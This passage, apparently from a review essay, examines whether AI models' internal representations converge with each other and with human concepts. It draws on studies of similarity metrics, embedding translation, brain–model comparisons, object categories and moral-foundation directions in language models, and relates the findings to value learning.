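or zero if *s* is below *t*. A raw score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17 if the threshold is 0.4, but only to 0.49 if the threshold is 0.02.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only the distances between nearby items showed no alignment after calibration. They concluded that networks' representations increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things.

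In the robot example, this kind of agreement did not settle the case of the cloth. Each table has the same nearest neighbour in networks A and B, and the networks' results differ only because the distances differ.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

Neighbour overlap ignores distances and covers only nearby items, while CKA uses distances and covers all items. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that comparing these two measures can't show which difference matters, so it tested four combinations, with and without distances, for nearby items and for the whole set.

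They compared the whole set without distances by using the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. The tree for the six tables joins each one to the next in the list, from the wiped table to the jam. Networks A and B have the same five links, so their overlap is 1, even though the link from the polished table to the cloth has length 2 in one and 5 in the other.

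You et al. tested 12 language models against 17 vision models, again with 1,024 pictures and captions, and calibrated the scores by shuffling. All 204 pairs agreed more than expected by chance, both on neighbours and on the tree, and agreement generally grew with model size. This suggested that networks converge on the overall arrangement of items as well as on small neighbourhoods.

They then gave less credit for a shared link the more its length differed between the two networks. The weight of a link is

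exp(−|log *d*ᴬ − log *d*ᴮ| / τ),

where *d*ᴬ and *d*ᴮ are its lengths, after adjusting for the overall scale of each network, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. A link that is 10 per cent longer in one network gets a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost nothing when τ is 0.01.

| Strictness (τ) | Share of neighbour score that remains | Share of tree score that remains |
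|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall as the test became stricter, so the decline alone shows little. It matters more that larger models no longer had a clear advantage. If networks were converging on distances too, the larger ones should have kept that advantage under the strict test.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) disputed both the claim about trees and the earlier one about CKA. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and three of the five links in the example are of this kind. In the vision and language models, such links made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared, so agreement between trees mostly reflects agreement on nearest neighbours. The remaining links still matched more often than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could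 not establish that this agreement grew with size.

They also found that calibration can remove a real trend. The chance level for the best match over all layers rises with the number of dimensions a network effectively uses, which can penalize larger models. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the language model or at its end, the trend in CKA with model size kept its direction after calibration. They therefore regard convergence on the overall geometry as an open question. This seems fair, since the answer currently depends on which layers researchers compare.

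### Finer distinctions

A set of 1,024 pictures has few examples of most kinds of object. If its only car is a red sports car, that car's nearest neighbour may be a lorry. Two networks can then give the same nearest neighbour without sharing any concept finer than "vehicle".

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the set of items from which neighbours are chosen. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours was 0.135 with 1,024 items but only 0.008 with 15 million. In the larger set, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Agreement stayed stable when the neighbours compared were always the closest 1 per cent of the set.

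Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set lie closer to the original item. Koepke and colleagues also say the test becomes finer as the set grows, and they conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Better language models and richer captions did not close the gap, and the advantage of stronger language models levelled off among recent ones.

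A concept such as "furniture" might therefore transfer from a text model to an image model, but "clean table" might not, because it separates things that look and sound much alike. The result is less worrying for two systems of the same kind, since the overlap between two image models, or between two text models, stayed stable as the set grew.

### Before and after a decision

Two systems could represent a situation similarly and still use that representation differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday events. They took each model's point of decision to be the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Across the 91 pairs of models, average representational similarity (CKA)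 was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

Usama and Chang take this to mean that the models encode questions similarly but work out answers differently. The 0.875 is weaker evidence of learned agreement than it looks, because they used CKA without calibration. In a separate check, untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained networks scored 0.612. Much of the similarity may therefore come from a shared design. That would not by itself explain the fall after the decision. However, the paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, so the size of the fall needs an independent check.

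Usama and Chang also examined whether information that two models share affects what the models do. They trained a classifier to predict from one model's activity whether that model's answer would be right. On other models, the classifier was correct 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the part of a model's activity that the classifier relied on, between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of answers changed, depending on which questions they used.

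These effects are small, but they illustrate a risk in transferring a concept from one system to another. Suppose someone finds the pattern that indicates hidden crumbs in one robot and a matching pattern in another. The second robot's plans might not depend on that pattern, in which case strengthening it would not stop the robot from using cloths.

### Translation without paired examples

The best evidence for a common structure may come from translating between embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to translate one model's embeddings into another's. The program had less to go on than Quine's linguist, who could see the same rabbit as the speaker. It received embeddings of a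 million texts from one model and of a million different texts from the other, with no matched pairs.

The program searches for a translation that makes one model's embeddings indistinguishable, as a group, from the other model's real embeddings. Translating an embedding there and back should also return the original, and embeddings that were close together should stay close. These requirements depend only on the shapes of the two collections, so the program could not find the right match if the shapes had little in common.

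To test a translation, Jha and colleagues looked for its closest match among 8,192 real embeddings. For new texts from the same source as the training data, the closest match was correct 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. Some pairs shared an underlying network, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. But the method also worked for pairs built on different networks, where untranslated embeddings did no better than chance.

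The results varied much more for medical records, which differ from the encyclopedia text used in training. The right record ranked first in 100 per cent of cases for the best pairs and 1 per cent for the worst. In one of the worst cases, the translated embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the right ones, where 1 means identical direction, but the right record ranked about 1,414th on average. A translated embedding can therefore be close to the right one and still not be accurate enough to distinguish one patient's record from another's.

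Translations to or from a model trained on both images and text also varied widely in accuracy, from almost no correct matches to 72 per cent. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

If a concept occupies a region of one model's space, a translator like this could map that region into another model's space without anyone labeling examples for the second model. This is encouraging for two text models used on familiar material, but a learner's values matter most in unfamiliar situations. The results on medical records suggest that a translation could fail in those situations even after passing every test on ordinary text.

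### Looking for shared features

Matching individual concepts would be more useful still. Huh and colleagues describe earlier work that found single neurons responding to the same visual patterns in several vision models. In language models, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders, one of the methods Kirchner compared, to look for shared features. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares features found this way in different models, and *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes a single dictionary of features for several models.

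Before comparing two models, it helps to know how consistently the method finds the same features in one model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same part of the same language model with the same data, changing only the random starting point. In one case, with 131,000 possible features, only 30 per cent were shared between runs. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, rather than a complete list of the features the network really uses.

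The mismatch may be less serious than this figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and predict text. The others mostly respond to rare details of how words are written. These unstable features differ individually, but together they cover the same region of the network's activity each time. Similarly, two hikers could describe every place on the same map without sharing a direction, if one used distances north and east and the other used distances north-east and north-west.

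Two models that yield different features may still contain the same information. For example, one might represent a gear's speed and temperature separately, while the other represents mixtures of the two. Matching features are also weaker evidence of a shared concept if the method used to find them helped create the match. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) observes that most recent methods for aligning representations and extracting concepts assume that a common hidden source produced the data. Features found this way partly reflect that assumption, so showing that two models use the same concept requires a further test, such as changing a feature and watching what the model does.

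### Shared neighbours and the edge of a concept

Similarity scores also don't determine what a representation is about. An image classifier might have an internal state that activates for wolves and for dogs in snow. The state could represent wolves and sometimes be mistaken, or it could represent "wolf or dog in snow" and always be right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of how representations vary together can't resolve it, because two networks with the same state would get a perfect similarity score whichever description was correct. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may require examining how networks use their representations in tasks.

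Agreement about neighbours helps a teacher in one respect, because a correction spreads to the same cases in both networks. Suppose the owner now tells both robots that the table with a cloth over crumbs is dirty. Its nearest neighbour in both networks is the table with the newspaper, so both robots will count that one as dirty too, and they will then agree about all six tables. In a vision model and a language model that share fewer than two neighbours in ten, a correction would often spread to different cases.

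But the owner has to know the correction is needed. If she tests only the robot with network B, it will correctly call the covered tables dirty after the first two labels, and she will see no reason to add a third. If she then gives the same two labels to the robot with network A, that robot will keep covering crumbs with cloths.

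## Does agreement among AI systems imply agreement with humans?

Two robots may agree with each other about how to sort tables without agreeing with their owner. Evidence that AI systems converge with one another therefore does not establish that they converge with people, though the two are easy to conflate because the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts both.

### What two correlations imply about a third

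Suppose two AI systems and a person each give a score to every item in a set. If the person's scores correlate at *a* with the first system's and at *b* with the second's, the correlation between the two systems must be at least

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If both systems correlate with the person at 0.95, the minimum correlation between them is 0.9025 − 0.0975, or 0.805. Two systems that match the same person very closely therefore have to match each other fairly closely. The minimum falls quickly as the match with her gets worse. It is 0.28 when both correlate with her at 0.8, and slightly below zero at 0.7, where two systems could each capture a different part of her judgment and be uncorrelated with each other.

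Agreement between two AI systems does not imply that either agrees with a person. Their scores can correlate at 0.9, or even be identical, while both correlate with the person's at zero. For example, the positions of the six tables in networks A and B correlate at 0.93. Suppose the owner wants to keep a guest with a nut allergy away from the polished table, because the polish contains walnut oil, and from the table with crumbs, which came from a nut cake. If she scores those two tables 1 and the others 0, her scores correlate at 0.09 with network A and −0.09 with network B.

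Agreement between AI systems is useful evidence of agreement with people only once someone has shown that one of the systems matches people well. If network A correlated with the owner at 0.95 and with network B at 0.95, then B would have to correlate with her at 0.805 or more. But if A correlated with her at only 0.5 and with B at 0.9, B's correlation with her could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.83.

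Convergence among AI systems does not guarantee agreement with people, but it could make agreement more likely, depending on what causes the convergence.

### Three reasons why AI systems might agree

AI systems might agree because the world has a structure that any good learner will find. They might also agree because they learn from data that people made, or because their builders use similar architectures and training objectives.

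| Why AI systems agree | Would people agree with them for the same reason? | Would the agreement last in systems that learn from other data? |
|---|---|---|
| The structure of the world | Yes, for the parts of the world that both deal with | Yes, if the new data cover the same parts |
| Human-made training data | Yes, for the concepts that the data carry | No |
| Shared architecture and objectives | No | Yes, as long as builders keep the same designs |

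Agreement among AI systems supports the natural abstraction hypothesis only if it comes from the structure of the world. Human-made data can produce the same agreement. For example, a language model may group tomatoes with vegetables because cooks write about them that way, and a second model trained on the same recipes will do the same. Both models will agree with the cooks, but there would be no reason to expect this grouping from a system that learned about plants from laboratory instruments.

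This matters for value learning because a learner might not always depend on human text and photographs. If it came to learn mostly from its own experiments or from simulations, any agreement that came from human data could disappear. Agreement due to shared design might remain, in which case the systems would still match one another without matching people.

Most studies compare existing models that have all three things in common, so they can show that models resemble people without showing why.

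### Vision models and the human brain

In the largest comparison, *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used brain recordings of four people looking at thousands of photographs. The recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates the activity of small brain regions from changes in blood flow. The team gave the same photographs to 594 vision models and the photographs' captions to 36 language models, then used a form of CKA to measure how similarly the models and the brains represented the pictures.

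Models that did better on standard tests were more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. These correlations measure how closely similarity tracked test performance, not how similar the models were to the brain. The language models never saw the pictures, so their similarity to the brains of people in the scanner probably came mostly from what each picture showed, such as a dog on a beach.

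Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training. Vision models reached about 85 per cent of their final similarity to the brain after 20 per cent of training, while their accuracy rose more slowly. The researchers suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards high performance. This order is weak evidence for that, because a network might learn the features it shares with brains quickly and take much longer to learn to use them.

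The researchers then grouped the models by how well each layer matched each region of the brain. Architecture was the main influence on the grouping, and language models often clustered by family, such as Llama or Qwen. If only the structure of the world shaped these representations, a model's design should matter less.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, tested more directly whether models that agree with one another also agree with people. Their reference was the vision model with the best results on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the objects in photographs. They chose it without using brain data, because models close to a reference chosen for its similarity to the brain would be expected to resemble the brain too. Models closer to the reference also predicted activity in the human visual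 cortex better.

Yu and colleagues link both kinds of agreement to local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which similar items can differ. Doubling the search radius around an item doubles the number of neighbours found if the items lie along a line, and quadruples it if they are spread over a flat surface. Models with a lower dimension among close neighbours tended to be more accurate and more similar to both the reference model and the brain. Larger models and more training data lowered this dimension.

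This is the best evidence that agreement among AI systems is correlated with agreement with humans, at least for vision. But the correlation is across models, and it could arise because all good vision models learn the same structure in the world, or because the best ones have learned most from photographs that people took.

### Changing only the training images

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) separated some of these causes in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained three copies of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels, on 10 million images each. One copy was trained on ordinary photographs from sources such as public Instagram posts and street views, another on satellite images, and the third on microscope images of cells.

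To compare a model with a brain, they fitted a linear map to predict brain activity from the model's activity, and tested it on new pictures. Training made all three copies more similar to the brain. The copy trained on ordinary photographs ended up closest to the brain in most of the regions they examined, including the first area of the cortex to process visual input.

Because the copies had the same design, the differences between them must come from the images. The improvement they all showed is better evidence for the influence of the world's structure, since nobody chose the shapes of cells or coastlines to suit human concepts. Raugel and colleagues say that the satellite and cell images supported partial convergence in early visual areas, and suggest that different environments share simple visual statistics. Edges and textures might be examples. This does not show that a model trained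 on cell images would acquire the concept of a chair.

In a larger model trained on ordinary photographs, similarity to the brain also took longer to develop in higher regions, those further from the first visual area. The correlation between distance and delay was 0.91. Increasing model size mainly improved the match with these higher regions. The average correlation with brain activity rose only slightly, from 0.096 for the smallest model to 0.107 for one about fifty times larger.

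The advantage of ordinary photographs has several possible explanations. They show the world roughly as human eyes see it, and they record what people thought worth photographing. The test pictures were also ordinary photographs, which were unfamiliar to the models trained on satellite and cell images. Recordings from a robot that wandered through houses and streets could help separate the first two explanations, because they would show everyday scenes that nobody had selected. If a model trained on them matched the brain just as well, human choices about what to photograph would matter less.

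### When greater accuracy makes models less like primates

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, examined how well vision models predict the activity of neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. They report that predictions improved as models became more accurate on ImageNet, up to about 70 per cent accuracy, when the best models explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate models made worse predictions.

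A second set of monkey recordings gave a similar result with a large collection of models. Of these, 111 were as accurate as people on a version of ImageNet, and four were more accurate. One of the four, released in 2023, predicted the neurons' activity no better than a model from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues think the newer models recognize objects by different features than people do. To test this, they used an online game in which people highlight the parts of a picture that identify an object. They compared these highlights with the parts that most influenced each model's decision. The best-matching model explained about half of the variation in people's highlights. Models that were more accurate than this one matched much less well, and some relied on backgrounds, textures or labels in the picture. A watermark, for example, can help identify an object if one company took most of the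 photographs of it.

When the researchers also trained models to rely on the parts of images that people had highlighted, the models' decisions became more human-like and they predicted the monkey neurons' responses better. Neural networks can therefore learn human-like visual strategies, but the improvement here came from extra human data, as we would expect from the second cause.

These results seem to contradict those of Shen and colleagues. Part of the conflict could come from summarizing a curve with a single correlation. Suppose six models have accuracies of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent, and explain 20, 30, 40, 50, 47 and 44 per cent of the variation in brain activity. The correlation between accuracy and variation explained is 0.85, even though the variation explained falls once accuracy passes 70 per cent.

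That doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Shen and colleagues report that similarity keeps rising as models approach the top test scores. The choice of models is unlikely to be the main explanation, since both groups took many of their vision models from the same software library. But Shen and colleagues used CKA to compare models with fMRI scans of people, while Linsley and colleagues fitted linear maps to recordings of individual neurons in monkeys. An fMRI scan averages over many neurons, so it could miss a difference that recordings of individual neurons reveal. Until someone applies both methods to the same brains and models, we can't tell whether the most capable vision models are still becoming more like us. The human highlights still make optimism hard to sustain, since they don't depend on monkeys or brain recordings.

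### How similar is similar enough?

No model could match a brain perfectly in these studies, because measurements are noisy and brains differ. Researchers therefore compare a model's score with a ceiling, and the choice of ceiling can make the same model look mediocre or nearly perfect.

Yu and colleagues used repeated recordings of the same person to estimate the best possible score, called a noise ceiling. In some higher visual areas, the typical model reached about 60 per cent of that ceiling. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that researchers should also report how well one brain predicts another. By that standard, the best models reach about 90 per cent of the ceiling on some common tests of vision in monkeys and people.

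Both figures could describe the same model. Suppose repeated recordings of a woman's brain score 0.9 at predicting her responses, her brother's brain scores 0.6 and a model scores 0.54. The model reaches 60 per cent of the first ceiling and 90 per cent of the second. The second percentage is higher because her brother's brain, like the model, misses a good deal about her responses.

The second ceiling seems right for asking whether an AI system is more alien than another person. It is less suitable for deciding whether a system is safe to rely on, because a model and a brother could fall short of it by the same amount but on very different matters. The model might differ on what counts as a person, and the brother on how vividly he sees colours.

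The high scores also come mostly from vision. Feather and colleagues report that in part of the monkey frontal cortex, the best models predict activity far less well than another monkey's brain does. A value learner needs concepts of harm and ownership as well as the ability to recognize a table, so a good match in the visual cortex covers only part of what it needs.

### Mistakes on distorted pictures

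Another way to compare people and models is to look at which mistakes they make. Two observers who each misidentify 20 of 100 pictures are equally accurate, but they might fail on the same 20 pictures or on different ones. If their errors were unrelated, they would both misidentify about four of the same pictures.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used pictures of objects that earlier researchers had blurred, faded or otherwise distorted. They ranked the distortions by how much each reduced people's accuracy. This let them compare models and people on pictures of similar difficulty and leave out pictures so distorted that people could only guess.

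The two main measures were whether two observers fail on the same pictures and whether they choose the same wrong label when both fail. On the first measure, people agreed with one another more than almost any model agreed with them. On the second, several models came close to the level of agreement between people when the distortion was mild. For instance, a person and a model might both mistake a slightly blurred bear for a dog, even if the model also fails on many pictures that people find easy.

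When pictures were mildly distorted, convolutional networks, which build up their analysis from small patches of a picture, made more human-like errors than vision transformers, which can relate distant patches directly. The order reversed when the distortion was severe. Under strong blur and some kinds of noise, the convolutional networks' failures had almost nothing in common with people's, which a test on fairly clear pictures would not have shown.

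Models trained on both pictures and text were the most consistently human-like. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge from language may lead these models to make the same confusions as people. If so, human-made data again explain part of the similarity. The study had only four people for each distortion, so the size of the gap between people and models is less certain than its direction.

These results are compatible with the evidence from brain scans, because a model can represent most pictures in a way that predicts brain activity and still fail on different pictures than people do. The pattern of errors seems more relevant for a learner that will act in unfamiliar conditions, because it shows how the model uses its representation when the usual clues are missing.

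### Object concepts in language models

To study how people organize objects, psychologists show them three at a time and ask which is the odd one out. Given a cup, a mug and a dog, most people would choose the dog. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million answers to questions of this kind, covering 1,854 objects, from language models, including multimodal ones, which can also process pictures.

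They used these answers to derive 66 dimensions that together capture which objects the models treat as similar. The resulting groups resembled those in people's minds. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), whose researchers took part in the study, reports that the dimensions correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories of object. Multimodal models made choices more like people's than the other models did.

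The similarity emerged "naturally", the word used in the title, only in the sense that nobody designed these 66 dimensions. The models had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and people write about cups and mugs in similar sentences. The result is good evidence that today's models have acquired human object concepts, but little evidence about whether a system without human data would acquire them too.

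In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) found a more limited match. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from classic psychological experiments. For each of more than 40 models, they grouped the items by the model's internal representations and compared these groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groups, the models typically reached about 0.55 at their best layer.

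People also consider some members of a category more typical than others. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and an orange a more typical fruit than a squash. Shani and colleagues measured how close a model's representation of each item was to its representation of the category, such as "robin" to "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's ratings of typicality was below 0.2.

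People and models do arrange things differently within a category, but this may not affect the models' answers. The researchers measured the distance between internal representations of words and did not ask the models which bird was more typical. A model could answer that question correctly using information that the distance leaves out. The researchers also needed access to the models' internals, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5.

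They also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Their score adds the number of bits needed to identify an item's group to the average spread of items within the groups, and a lower score is better. For example, if eight animals are split into two equal groups, identifying an animal's group takes one bit. The models' groups scored better than the human categories, but part of this advantage comes from k-means clustering, the method used to form the models' groups, which works by reducing the spread. The weak match on typicality is stronger evidence that the concepts differ.

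Model size made surprisingly little difference to how well models matched human categories. BERT-large, which is small by current standards, scored 0.60 and did as well as or better than models a hundred times larger. Shen and colleagues, however, found that better language models were much more similar to the brain. Both findings can be right, because the first concerns how models group single words and the second concerns how they represent descriptions of whole scenes.

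### Concepts that depend on the senses

A person's concept of a rose includes its smell and the prick of its thorns. A model that learned only from text has read about these things without experiencing them. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' representations of about 4,442 words. The models matched people well on features that don't depend on the senses or bodily movement, and poorly on those that do.

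*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) reports the same division and lists emotion among the features that models can learn from language alone. Emotions involve the body too, but people write a great deal about what makes them happy or afraid, and much less about how it feels to turn a door handle.

More recent work complicates this division. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated with 21 language models two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept, and found a large and consistent gap between people and models for abstract concepts. Earlier experiments showed that people draw on sensations, feelings and social situations even when they describe abstract nouns.

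The results may differ because of the tasks. A model asked to rate how strongly a word is linked to emotion has to answer a question about emotion, but a model asked to list the word's properties may not mention emotion at all. Listing properties is closer to what a learner does when it has to interpret an instruction without further help. *The Grounding Gap* also found signs of internal features related to sensation, inner states and social life in one family of models, so these models may have some of the distinctions that people use but give them less weight.

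If missing sensory experience is the cause, cameras and robot bodies might narrow the gap. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* suggests that partial access to the senses could be enough, but also that more sensory training may not bring a proportional improvement. A robot's senses would still differ from ours, since it could measure the pressure on its fingers precisely without having anything that resembles pain.

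### The best-fitting model can be the wrong one

Many of these comparisons depend on fitting a model to human data before scoring it. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether this procedure can identify the right model when the answer is known. They used 20 vision models and 4.5 million human answers to odd-one-out questions.

Each vision model gives a similarity, *S*, to every pair of objects. The probability that it chooses the dog as the odd one out depends on how similar the other two objects are:

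exp(*S*(cup, mug)/*T*) / [exp(*S*(cup, mug)/*T*) + exp(*S*(cup, dog)/*T*) + exp(*S*(mug, dog)/*T*)].

If the cup and mug have a similarity of 3 and the other pairs have a similarity of 1, the model chooses the dog 79 per cent of the time when *T* is 1. When *T* is 2, its choices are more random and the figure falls to 58 per cent.

Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation to each model, stretching and mixing its features so that its answers matched people's as well as possible. They also adjusted *T* so that the answers varied as much as people's do. They then used one fitted model to generate a new set of artificial answers. Finally, they tested how well each of the 20 models, starting again from its original features, could predict these answers, which the model that had produced them should predict best.

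With a few thousand answers, the model that had produced them won less than 20 per cent of the time. With 100,000, a typical size for a small experiment, it still won less than half the time, and with 4.2 million it won less than 80 per cent of the time. The errors followed a pattern, with one particular model often winning when another had produced the answers.

Fitting can hide differences, as the household robot illustrates. Suppose its network records both how even a table's surface looks and whether there are crumbs, but gives evenness ten times the weight. Its owner cares mostly about crumbs. A linear transformation can shrink the evenness feature and enlarge the crumb feature until the network predicts her judgments well. A second robot that weighted crumbs more heavily from the start would score about the same after fitting, even though it would wipe crumbs up and the first robot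 would cover them with a cloth.

Without fitting, the models were easier to tell apart but predicted people's answers much less well. Avitan and Golan describe this as a trade-off between predicting accurately and identifying the right model. They caution that the problem could be more or less severe for brain recordings, and their percentages apply to these 20 models and this task. Real experiments are also harder because the human mind is not among the candidate models.

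The warning applies most directly to studies that fit linear maps, including those of Raugel, Yu and their colleagues and the work on monkey neurons. A high score in these studies shows that a model contains information about the distinctions a brain makes, in a form that a simple calculation can extract. It doesn't show that the model gives those distinctions the same importance as the brain does, so a model can predict brain activity well and still recognize an object by its watermark.

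Avitan and Golan recommend testing models on pictures chosen to make them disagree, which should reveal differences that don't show up on ordinary pictures. This would help decide which of several AI systems is most like a person. But if every system recognized the object in a picture by the same watermark, they would agree on it, and a search for disagreements would miss that picture.

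## Do AI systems represent value concepts as humans do?

A system could sort cups, dogs and birds exactly as people do and still have a different concept of harm. Harm, fairness and consent have no characteristic shape or colour. The same cut can be surgery or assault depending on whether the patient agreed to it, and her agreement doesn't count if someone lied to get it. To apply such concepts to a new case, a learner has to know what people want, feel and expect of one another. Yudkowsky expected the worst mismatch in value concepts for a similar reason, because he considered human values heavily reflective.

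But people also write about these things often. Novels, court judgments and advice columns are full of verdicts on who wronged whom, and language models are trained to predict such text. If Bushnaq is right about efficient predictors, these models should end up with variables that represent what people value. Several recent studies have looked for such variables.

### Moral categories inside language models

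Much of this work uses moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched for these five in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and the rest were the same models after further training to follow instructions.

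The researchers started from short scenarios that psychologists had sorted by moral foundation, such as a man whipping his pony for escaping from its pen. GPT-5-mini wrote more in the same style, to make about 200 per category, and human experts checked them. Another category contained breaches of convention that aren't moral wrongs. For each foundation, the researchers averaged a model's internal activity over its scenarios and subtracted the average over contrasting ones. This gave a direction in the model's internal space for each foundation, such as care, and a text's score for that foundation is how far it lies along the direction. They then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

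For all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, moral content scored higher than the baseline of mere convention, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a moral item would outscore a baseline item about 55 per cent of the time at the smallest gap and 69 per cent at the largest, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Even these gaps come from the best layer for each combination. The paper calls the models' encoding "isomorphic to human judgment", which seems much too strong. But the directions do carry some information about human labels, and since base models have these directions, learning to predict text is apparently enough to produce them.

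Yu, Yi and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect a model's output. Using a technique called steering, they added a direction to the model's activity while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 cases, the answers moved in proportion to the amount added, and subtracting the direction moved them the other way. Further training weakened the effect of steering in the Qwen models and strengthened it in Mistral and the smaller Llama model.

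In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the angles between the directions for different moral foundations in three base models from one developer, adding liberty as a sixth foundation. To find each direction, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a flat boundary through a model's internal space, to tell sentences about one foundation from matched neutral sentences. The cosine similarity between directions averaged 0.26 for the moral foundations and 0.013, almost a right angle, for six unrelated concepts, such as tense and topic. The models therefore seem to have distinct moral categories with something in common, although Reblitz-Richardson allows that the common part could be emotional charge rather than morality.

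Psychologists usually separate the moral foundations that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) from those that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this division in the model, but the test could hardly have detected it. There are only ten ways to split six things into two groups of three, so a perfect match would arise by chance one time in ten. A more informative result came from an algorithm that grouped moral sentences by the model's activity, without seeing their labels. The groups had almost nothing to do with the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. So although a probe can find the categories a researcher specifies, the model's activity doesn't fall into them by itself.

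The directions also depend on the examples used to find them. When Reblitz-Richardson derived each direction again from the psychologists' scenarios, the new and original directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations within the original set of sentences were more similar, with an average cosine of 0.41 by the same method. The second set had just five scenarios per foundation, so much of the discrepancy could be noise. Still, a researcher who has found "the care direction" in one set of sentences should not assume that another set would yield the same one.

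Values also conflict, and a learner needs to know how people weigh them. The same study used 300 short dilemmas, such as one about a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. The directions for the two foundations in conflict accounted for about 12 per cent of the direction for the dilemma, compared with about 4 per cent for unrelated foundations. Some of the rest probably reflects the style of the stories. The measurement shows that both concerns are present, but not which would outweigh the other.

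### How values fit together

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged people's basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as kindness to those close to us and concern for everyone, tend to go together, while opposite ones, such as independence and conformity, tend to conflict. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether directions inside language models have the same arrangement. They used a version with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, so two values *k* steps apart should have a similarity of

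cos(18° × *k*).

This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

The researchers derived a direction for each value from pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the value and the other neutral. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the similarities between directions from the best method had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the theory. In the version trained to follow instructions, the correlation fell to 0.33. Larger models in the same family matched the theory better.

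Some of the methods take the difference between the model's activity on the two kinds of answer. Others search for any direction that makes the model prefer the answer expressing the value. Both kinds of method were about equally good at steering the chosen value. But with the second kind, the correlation with the circle was at most 0.12 in either version of Qwen3.5-9B, too low to distinguish from zero, and steering one value shifted the others less predictably. A method can therefore make a model favour kindness without finding a direction that relates to the model's other values as kindness relates to our other values.

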